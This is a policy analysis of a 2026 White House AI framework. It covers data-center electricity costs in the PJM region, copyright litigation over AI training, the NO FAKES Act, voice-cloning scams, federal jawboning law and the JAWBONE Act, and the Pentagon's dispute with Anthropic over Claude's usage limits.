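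Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill. Mollenkamp reports that a planned amendment to the Senate's text includes a measure from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin. The measure would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly" promoted or facilitated the abuse. Because victims would have to prove more than carelessness, the measure may not create the "open-ended" liability the White House warned against.

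## Data-center electricity costs and permitting

The first two recommendations in section II concern electricity. The White House asks Congress to "ensure that residential ratepayers do not experience increased electricity costs" because of new AI data centers, and to speed up federal permits so that AI developers can generate power at their own sites. The first recommendation is demanding because "ensure" leaves no room for even a small increase. However, it protects only households, so a bakery or a farm could still pay more.

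### How a data center raises a household's bill

Suppose a data center that needs 500 megawatts (MW) opens in a region where other customers need 10,000 MW. Two million households use 40% of that 10,000 MW.

A utility builds a power line and substations for a data center, and customers repay the cost through their rates. If the upgrades cost $63 million a year and the utility splits that cost in proportion to power use, the data center pays $3 million and the other customers pay $60 million.

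Higher capacity prices can cost households much more. In some regions, the grid operator uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a later year. In the simplest version, every plant gets the same price. New plants take years to build, so a little extra demand can raise the price a lot. If the price rises from $50,000 to $100,000 per MW, existing customers pay $1 billion instead of $500 million for their 10,000 MW, even though the data center pays full price for its own 500 MW.

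The data center may also never open. If the utility has built a power plant for it that costs $100 million a year, other customers may have to pay that cost, minus whatever the utility earns by selling the power elsewhere.

| Cause | Extra cost per household per year | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades shared by all customers | $12 | The data center pays for the upgrades |
| Higher capacity price | $100 | New power plants open when the data center does |
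| A plant built for a canceled data center | Up to $20 | A contract that makes the developer pay anyway |

A data center can also lower bills if the grid has spare capacity. If the region's existing grid costs $1 billion a year, the data center pays about $48 million of that, which saves each household almost $10 a year.

### Prices and demand in the PJM region

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale power market for about 66 million people, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. Its July 2026 capacity auction reached the price cap while its reserve shortfall grew, according to *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026). The firm that monitors PJM's market attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's cost to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland,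 2026). That is about $95 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. The auction was for 2028-29, so the cost is not yet on customers' bills. The monitor also attributes to data centers nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions.

*Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure. The 9% is a share of all wholesale costs, which also include the electricity itself. The monitor reported in August that those costs had risen 46%, to $56.7 billion for the year to date.

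*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mainly blames PJM for a rise of about 20% in the region's power bills. It estimates that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Extra demand and PJM's errors could both be responsible, because a badly designed auction can make prices rise more than necessary when demand grows.

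Another risk is paying for capacity to meet demand that never arrives. PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to serve data centers, but utilities then lowered their forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If PJM had already contracted for the full amount, someone would be paying for thousands of megawatts beyond what the new forecasts show. In November, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

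### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House wants Congress to act "in accordance with" the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement that Trump announced in his State of the Union address in February. Executives from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed it on March 4, according to The Washington Times (2026). The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) lists their main promises:

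- They will "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need.
- They will pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay "whether they use the electricity or not".
- They will invest in local communities and coordinate with grid operators.

If the companies keep these promises, they will prevent most of the costs in the example. The exception is the capacity price, because the companies did not clearly promise that new plants would open as soon as the data centers do. If a data center opens in 2027 and its power plant in 2031, households could pay higher prices for four years.

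Trump proclaimed the pledge national policy, but he did not assign an agency to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking it. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the approach as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates". But sixteen days after the proclamation, the White House asked Congress for a law.

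*Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that almost 200 more signers joined the pledge in July, including utilities and most Republican governors. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. The utilities' signatures matter because a technology company cannot set its own electricity rate. Energy experts still doubted that the pledge would do much for consumers.

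Contracts between utilities and data-center developers are easier to enforce. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes several that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved, including one between Amazon and a Pennsylvania utility. These contracts generally require developers to provide financial security, make up any shortfall in expected payments, and pay a fee if they cancel. FERC commissioner Judy Chang warned that separately negotiated contracts may not protect customers well enough.

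### How Congress could write the pledge into law

State utility commissions set the retail rates that households pay, while FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Congress could probably take over the regulation of retail rates, but it cannot order state officials to adopt a federal rule. If it leaves retail rates to the states, it can still regulate through FERC or ask states to consider a rule.

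Republicans chose to ask the states to make very large customers pay the full added cost of the generation, transmission and distribution upgrades they require. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced a bill in July that would add this standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, according to *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026). Under that act, state commissions must consider certain federal standards but may reject them, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982).

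Many states are already moving this way by adopting "large-load tariffs", special rates for very large customers. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the Republican bill would "largely reinforce" this trend (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). These tariffs would probably survive the White House's proposed preemption because they usually apply to any large customer, such as a steel mill, not just data centers. A state surcharge on AI data centers alone would be more vulnerable.

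A bill from Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, would instead direct FERC to write binding rules that make large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. This would be much stronger than a duty to consider a standard, but it might not solve the problem of capacity prices. In the example above, each household would save the $12 for upgrades but might still pay the $100 for capacity.

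### The Senate vote in September

The House passed its version of the Republican bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, 417-3 on September 16. The bill would have required state regulators to start considering the standard within a year of enactment and finish within two. On September 17, Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Heinrich objected because the standard was optional, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, then blocked Heinrich's bill.

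On September 30, the Senate voted 57-43 to take up the House bill, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that four Democrats supported it. Husted called it "the only path that we can take today". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, replied that Republicans "want it optional, which means zero".

Schumer was right that the bill would not have required any state to change its rates, so it fell well short of the White House's request to "ensure" that households don't pay more. But the vote was also about the election. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) notes that passing the bill could have helped Husted, who was in a close race and whose opponent's campaign ads called him the "face of data centers".

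### What FERC has done

In October 2025, the energy secretary asked FERC to speed up grid connections for large customers. On June 18, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for these customers or propose new ones. The orders cover preventing cost shifting, among other subjects, but according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, they do not themselves change any tariff.

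FERC also said it would guard against cost shifting among transmission customers and leave the protection of retail customers to the states. FERC can therefore make a utility pay for the line to a new data center, but only the state commission can stop the utility from passing the cost on to households. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not settle who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

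In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The plan would have given data centers a strong reason to bring their own power, as the pledge's signers had promised.

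The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together and finish in one year instead of two. It would also show states which transmission costs come from data centers, so that states can bill the data centers for them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

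### Behind-the-meter power and federal permits

Behind-the-meter generation is power that a customer produces and uses on its own site without sending it through the public grid. The White House says encouraging it would speed up construction and make the grid more reliable. Supporters can also argue that it protects ratepayers. This is true in the simplest case, where a data center has its own new power plant and no grid connection, because it needs no utility lines and adds nothing to demand in the capacity auction.

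But most data centers want a grid connection as backup. If the 500 MW data center's turbines fail on the hottest afternoon of the year, the grid must have lines and power plants ready to replace them. If the data center pays only for the electricity it draws, other customers pay most of the cost of keeping those lines and plants ready. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers beside power plants, and Orrick reports that PJM then revised its behind-the-meter rules to charge costs to those who cause them.

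The effect on other customers also depends on whether the power plant is new. If a data center takes over the output of an existing plant, the rest of the region has less supply, and the capacity price can rise as if demand had grown. The pledge refers to "new generation", but the White House asks Congress to help developers "develop or procure" on-site power, which could include existing plants. Even a new gas plant adds to demand for the fuel that households use.

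The claim about reliability has a similar weakness. Data centers can help the grid by using on-site power when supplies are short, but switching to it suddenly and without coordination makes the grid harder to run. On July 22, data centers using nearly 3,900 MW unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance, the largest such event in PJM's history. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that these events affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM managed them safely and has asked FERC to approve rules that would keep data centers connected during such disturbances.

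The main permitting bill in Congress is the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025. It would narrow federal environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act and shorten the time for challenging them in court. These changes would help interstate gas pipelines and projects on federal land more than gas plants on private land, which often need no such review. The main federal requirement for those plants is usually a Clean Air Act permit, which a state agency normally issues. In mid-September 2026, Senate leaders were still describing a deal on energy permitting as only a possibility.

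### Local opposition

The White House would leave zoning to the states, so local officials could still refuse to allow a data center even if federal permits came faster, and many of their voters would like them to. The Associated Press reports that about 6 in 10 Americans, including most Republicans and most Democrats, support limiting the number of new data centers. A majority are very or extremely concerned about the effect on electricity prices or local water supplies.

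On-site power could increase this opposition because a gas plant beside a data center brings noise and exhaust to the neighbors, though it may avoid the need for a new transmission line in the region. If a county opposes a data center, developers could try to build on federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government. In July 2025, Trump told agencies to make federal land available for data centers.

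Husted argued that protecting ratepayers would also help the industry. He told the Senate that if people expect each new data center to raise their bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground". Some opponents probably are motivated by their bills, but lower bills would not satisfy people who object to the noise or water use.

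## Copyright, AI training and imitation of real people

Congress could follow all four recommendations on creators in section III without passing a law. The White House asks it to leave the main copyright dispute to the courts, to "consider" bills on licensing and digital replicas (AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness), and to keep monitoring the copyright cases. The section begins with a promise to protect creators from AI outputs that infringe their work, but none of the four recommendations would change the law on outputs.

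### The administration's position on training

To train a language model, a developer copies large amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. The White House believes that this does not violate copyright law, but acknowledges that "arguments to the contrary exist". It asks Congress to do nothing that would affect how judges resolve the question.

The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, calls leaving the legality of AI training to the courts a concession to creators. It is one, because the president believes training is lawful and could have asked Congress to say so in a statute. But waiting for the courts also suits developers, who can usually keep training models while the cases and appeals go on for years.

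### The four fair-use factors

Developers rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. It is a defense, so the developer has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors listed in the Copyright Act, with no fixed formula. The table shows how each factor applies when a developer trains a chatbot on a novel without permission.

| Factor | The novelist's argument | The developer's argument |
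|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | The developer copied the novel for profit, and its chatbot also writes fiction | The novel entertains readers, while the copy teaches a model patterns in language |
| Nature of the work | Fiction gets stronger protection than factual writing | The model learns general patterns, which nobody owns |
| Amount copied | The developer copied the whole novel | Training needs whole texts, and the public never sees the copy |
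| Effect on the market | AI-written novels take sales, and the developer could have paid for a license | The chatbot does not reproduce the novel, and copyright does not forbid competition |

The first and fourth factors usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether the new use is "transformative", meaning it has a different purpose from the original. Developers often cite *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that showed only snippets. Copyright owners prefer *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation on this factor. The foundation had licensed a Warhol portrait of Prince to a magazine, and the photographer could have licensed the picture it was based on for the same use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues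 that *Warhol* undermines many of the older decisions developers rely on.

The fourth factor is hardest to apply when a chatbot's writing competes with authors' books without copying their words. Suppose readers buy thousands of AI-written romances that repeat no sentence from an existing book, and a novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies to 6,000. Judges disagree about whether this "market dilution" counts as harm under copyright law.

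### The two California rulings and the Anthropic settlement

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as was scanning print books Anthropic had bought. He compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that AI-generated works would dilute the market for their books. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal.

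Neither ruling settles the question for other companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both depended on the evidence before the judge, and other judges don't have to follow either one.

Alsup also held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. The company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so damages could have reached $72 billion. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

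In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) calls the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement a benchmark for developers "training on unlicensed material". This is misleading because the settled claims were about piracy. Under Judge Alsup's ruling in the case, a developer could buy a used paperback for $5, scan it and train on it without owing the author anything.

### The ROSS ruling

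In the first US appeals court ruling on AI training, the Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026, that ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research AI start-up that closed in 2021, had not made fair use of material from its competitor Westlaw. ROSS wanted a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

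In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Thomson Reuters's headnotes for a very similar purpose and aspired to compete with it directly. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to ROSS. The judge also pointed out that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones.

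Copyright owners expect the ruling to matter for chatbots anyway. Madigan (2026) argues this for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all. Its objection concerns "merger", the rule that nobody can own the words for an idea if there are very few ways to express it.

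The law firm Sterne Kessler points to an earlier Third Circuit decision, from April 2026, about UpCodes, a website that republished copyrighted technical standards after governments had written them into building codes. UpCodes had copied the standards word for word, but the court found that this was probably fair use, partly because the standards' owner had failed to prove that it lost business. Evidence of lost customers may therefore matter more to the court than how new the technology is. A newspaper whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news might have such evidence, but most novelists would find it hard to get.

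### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. A dozen suits by authors and news publishers, including the Authors Guild and The New York Times, were combined in his court in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Record labels and Hollywood writers back the plaintiffs. The defendants' supporters include technology trade groups and the American Library Association. Stein had not ruled by mid-November, and the Third Circuit's decision does not bind him.

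On September 1, the Justice Department filed a statement in the case arguing that AI training is fair use. The filing does not contradict the framework, in which the White House asked only Congress to stay out of the dispute, but it makes the March language about deferring to judges look less neutral.

*DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026), a law professor's largely favorable analysis, explains that the Justice Department treated training separately from outputs, so a chatbot that reproduced an article could still infringe. The department also rejected dilution as a kind of harm, because copyright protects an author's expression and not her market share. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), the department warned that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. That argument is about industrial policy and doesn't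 show whether a particular newspaper lost money.

Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Copyright Office had taken a different view in May 2025, when it treated dilution as a possible harm and concluded that some but not all training would be fair use. Trump fired its director, Shira Perlmutter, the same month, and her lawsuit over the dismissal continues.

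### Collective licensing

In the second recommendation, the White House asks Congress to consider letting copyright owners negotiate as a group for payment from AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". A single novelist has almost no bargaining power, because a model trained on 500,000 books would be about as good without hers. If 100,000 authors negotiated together, a developer would have more reason to pay.

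Collective licensing carries antitrust risk because authors compete with one another, and competitors who agree on a price can be sued for price fixing. The music industry licenses songs collectively without a full antitrust exemption. ASCAP, an association of songwriters and music publishers, sells radio stations one license for millions of songs, and in *BMI v. CBS* (1979) the Supreme Court held that such licenses are not automatically illegal. But ASCAP has operated under a court-supervised antitrust settlement since 1941. Authors who jointly refused to deal with an AI developer would take a larger risk, and a company that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses.

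An exemption would let authors bargain together, but it would not give them much to sell. The White House says Congress should not address "when or whether such licensing is required", and if training is fair use, a developer doesn't need permission. A developer that sees a 30% chance of a court ordering it to pay a group of authors $1 billion would pay up to about $300 million to avoid that risk, plus what it would save in legal fees. If the Supreme Court later ruled for developers, the permission would be worth nothing.

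Copyright owners can still charge for things a developer cannot get by copying a published work, such as an archive behind a paywall or a steady supply of new articles. That may explain some deals, including Amazon's with The New York Times and OpenAI's with the publisher Axel Springer. The Copyright Alliance cites deals like these as proof that a licensing market exists.

Judges can count lost license fees as market harm if a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. If Congress made collective licensing easier, authors could argue more convincingly that unlicensed training costs them fees. The second recommendation could therefore affect the question that Congress would leave alone under the first.

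Sag doubts that licensing could ever cover what developers need. ASCAP handles millions of rights, but he argues that its model would not work for billions, and that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of the training data. Even a $1 billion fund shared among 10 billion web pages would pay only 10 cents a page, before subtracting the cost of finding the owners. This objection is much weaker for books, which have known publishers. The Anthropic settlement identified the owners of hundreds of thousands of them.

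### Blackburn's draft and the TRAIN Act

Senator Blackburn's rival draft takes the opposite position and explicitly excludes unauthorized AI training on copyrighted works from fair use, according to AI Musicpreneur, a music-business site. That would end the uncertainty and make licenses valuable, but it would also take the decision away from the courts. The Copyright Alliance still welcomed both documents, according to Complete Music Update's *Copyright Alliance welcomes separate AI documents published by White House and Congress* (2026).

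Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, warns in S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026) that Blackburn's rule might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly". A new company would have to license its training data or rely on works old enough to be in the public domain, while its established rivals had already trained on everything. Congress could remove that advantage by applying the rule to existing models too, but the richest companies would still find licenses easiest to afford.

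The TRAIN Act, which Blackburn supports, is a more modest option. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, reintroduced it in July 2025. Authors often cannot tell whether a developer used their work, because most companies keep their training data secret. The bill would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could presume that it had copied the work.

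The TRAIN Act is compatible with most of what the White House asked for, since it leaves fair use to judges. A developer could object that it would still "impact" the copyright cases by giving plaintiffs evidence they now lack. But the White House also asks Congress to watch for gaps in creators' protection, and an author's inability to find out whether she has a claim seems to be such a gap.

### A federal right against digital replicas

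Copyright protects a recording of a singer's song, but not the sound of her voice, so an AI clone of her voice singing a new song may not infringe any copyright she owns. Many states protect people against commercial use of their identity, though the protection varies by state. Tennessee extended its law to AI voice clones in 2024.

In the third recommendation, the White House asks Congress to consider a federal framework against the "unauthorized distribution or commercial use" of digital replicas. It wants the law to exempt parody, satire, journalism and other expression that the First Amendment protects, and to include safeguards against its use "to stifle free speech online".

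The NO FAKES Act is the main bill on the subject. Blackburn and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, lead it in the Senate, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026. The bill would give everyone, not just celebrities, an intellectual property right over digital replicas of themselves (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). Anyone who produced or distributed a replica without consent could be liable. This seems broader than the White House's wording, which covers distribution and commercial use but not a replica that someone makes and keeps private.

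The bill also limits the rights people can sign away. According to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a license must be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically, and last no more than 10 years during the person's lifetime. For example, an actor could let a studio recreate her face for one film, but could not sell the studio the right to use her face in any film forever.

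Websites could also be liable if they knew that a replica was unauthorized, according to Piracy Monitor. Classifying the right as intellectual property makes such claims easier to bring, because Section 230 does not protect websites from intellectual property claims. The bill would preempt future state laws on digital replicas, though in this case people would get a federal right in return.

S&P Global (2026) reports support from Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies. The main objections concern free speech. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* lists the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice among the opponents and puts the maximum penalty at $750,000. NetChoice argues that websites would have a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content.

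Suppose a comedian posts an AI video of a senator singing about his own corruption, and the senator's office complains. The video is probably legal satire, but the website hosting it loses almost nothing by taking it down and risks a large penalty if it leaves it up and a judge disagrees. An exception for satire helps the comedian in court, but it may not keep the video online. The White House's request to prevent abuse addresses this problem but doesn't propose a solution. One option is to penalize people who send false complaints.

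Some senators who voted for the bill had similar doubts. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Cruz and two other Republicans raised First Amendment concerns and the California Democrat Alex Padilla noted the burden on websites. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on June 24, which made it eligible for a floor vote. In *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Rep. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, describes a House version she introduced with the Pennsylvania Democrat Madeleine Dean.

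### AI impersonation scams

Criminals use the same voice-cloning technology to steal money. A scammer can clone a young man's voice from a short social media clip, then call his grandmother and claim he has been arrested and needs bail money. In section II, the White House asks Congress to "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against such scams, especially those aimed at older people.

In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn presents the NO FAKES Act as partly a response to voice-cloning scams, saying that AI should not give scammers "a free pass". But the bill would do little for a grandmother tricked by a copy of her grandson's voice. The new right would belong to the grandson, and a lawsuit is useless if nobody can find the scammer.

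The scam is already illegal because federal wire fraud law covers lies told over the phone, whether or not the caller uses AI. In 2024 the FCC ruled that its restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, and the FTC banned the impersonation of businesses and government agencies. The FTC also proposed extending that ban to the impersonation of individuals, which would include a caller posing as someone's grandson.

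The harder task is catching scammers, many of whom work from abroad. The FBI says Americans over 60 reported losing nearly $5 billion to internet crime in 2024, but that figure doesn't separate out crimes that involved AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 to raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Longer sentences probably won't deter a scammer who doesn't expect to be caught. More investigators, or faster ways for banks to freeze suspicious transfers, would fit the White House's request better, but the White House did not specify an amount of money or an agency to receive it.

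## Government pressure on what AI systems say

In Section IV, the White House makes two recommendations to Congress. The first is to stop the federal government from coercing AI companies and other technology providers to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". The second is to give Americans "an effective means" to seek redress when a federal agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information it provides.

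The second recommendation is broader. Suppose a health official asks a chatbot company to stop repeating a false rumor about a vaccine. The official makes no threats and has no obvious partisan motive, so the first recommendation doesn't apply. But the request could count as an agency effort to "dictate the information" a chatbot provides, and someone who believes the rumor might want to sue.

### The existing law on jawboning

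Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or carries. Under the First Amendment, officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but may not threaten it into suppressing lawful speech. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), after a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

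The Court applied the rule again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this would be unconstitutional coercion if true. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official to be threatening punishment to suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company felt threatened.

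In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that they lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs generally could not show which removals the officials had caused. Because they wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the officials would probably harm them again.

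Chatbot users would have even more trouble proving standing. People usually notice when a platform deletes their post, but someone who gets a bland answer about vaccines can't tell whether an official pressured the developer, the developer retrained the model for its own reasons, or the answer would have been bland anyway. In *Murthy*, the Court also rejected the idea that people can sue over the censorship of anyone they want to hear, calling it "startlingly broad."

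Suing federal officials for money damages is also difficult. The NRA could seek damages because a civil rights statute allows such suits against state officials. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against them for First Amendment retaliation without a statute authorizing it.

### What the JAWBONE Act would add

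Congress could fill some of these gaps with the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Cruz and the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in June. The bill would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, AI providers, websites or broadcasters into changing lawful content. Coercion includes taking, threatening or implying any "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Wyden calls Trump's threats against cable companies over late-night shows the most blatant example of jawboning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* lists the American Civil Liberties Union among the bill's other supporters.

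As introduced, the bill would let anyone harmed by a violation sue the agency or the official for damages and legal fees. A plaintiff seeking damages for past censorship would not need to show that more was likely, which removes one of the problems in *Murthy*. The plaintiff would still have to show that the government caused the harm, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive, but the bill would make evidence easier to find. If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, the judge could give the plaintiff 30 days to obtain relevant documents. Agencies would also have to use a central portal to log most of their communications with AI companies about content.

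The bill is stricter than the first recommendation in one way, because a plaintiff would not have to prove a "partisan or ideological" agenda, which officials rarely admit to having. The Biden officials in *Murthy*, for example, said they were protecting public health.

### Three test cases

A federal agency might ask a developer to stop its model from helping users break into hospital networks. Kraus warns that a broad reading of "censor expression" could restrict even good-faith requests like this one. The first recommendation would allow the request, since stopping cyberattacks isn't a partisan goal, but the second might not. The JAWBONE Act would allow it too, unless the agency implied that refusing would have consequences. Even then, the bill protects only lawful expression. Instructions for attacking a particular hospital might not qualify, but a general explanation of a software flaw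 probably would, because security professionals need such explanations to fix it.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers of these models may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

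The government can generally choose the tools its own staff use, and the JAWBONE Act has an exception for directions about an agency's official use of an AI system. But a developer that sells one model to both the government and the public may change the public's answers to keep a federal contract. The order doesn't require that, and a developer could make a separate version for the government. An agency that threatened to cancel a contract because of what the public version said would probably violate the bill. It might also violate the First Amendment, because in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the government cannot use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the funded program.

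The White House would say that its purchasing rule removes ideology from AI models. A critic could reply that deciding what counts as ideology is itself a political judgment.

The third case is a state law against algorithmic discrimination, like Colorado's original AI act. Section IV does not cover such a law, because both of its recommendations concern only the federal government. The law is not jawboning either, since a company can challenge a published statute directly, as xAI did. The recommendation would matter more if a federal civil rights agency told a developer to change a hiring model that rejected too many women. Kraus thinks the phrase "ideological agendas" implicitly criticizes safeguards against discrimination. The JAWBONE Act has an exception for lawful enforcement, so the agency could still act on a violation of employment law. A developer might also invoke section IV against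 the FTC's proposed statement on "truthful outputs", which is federal pressure on what models say.

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

The White House was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when it released the framework. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models.

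Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second treats the company as essential to national security.

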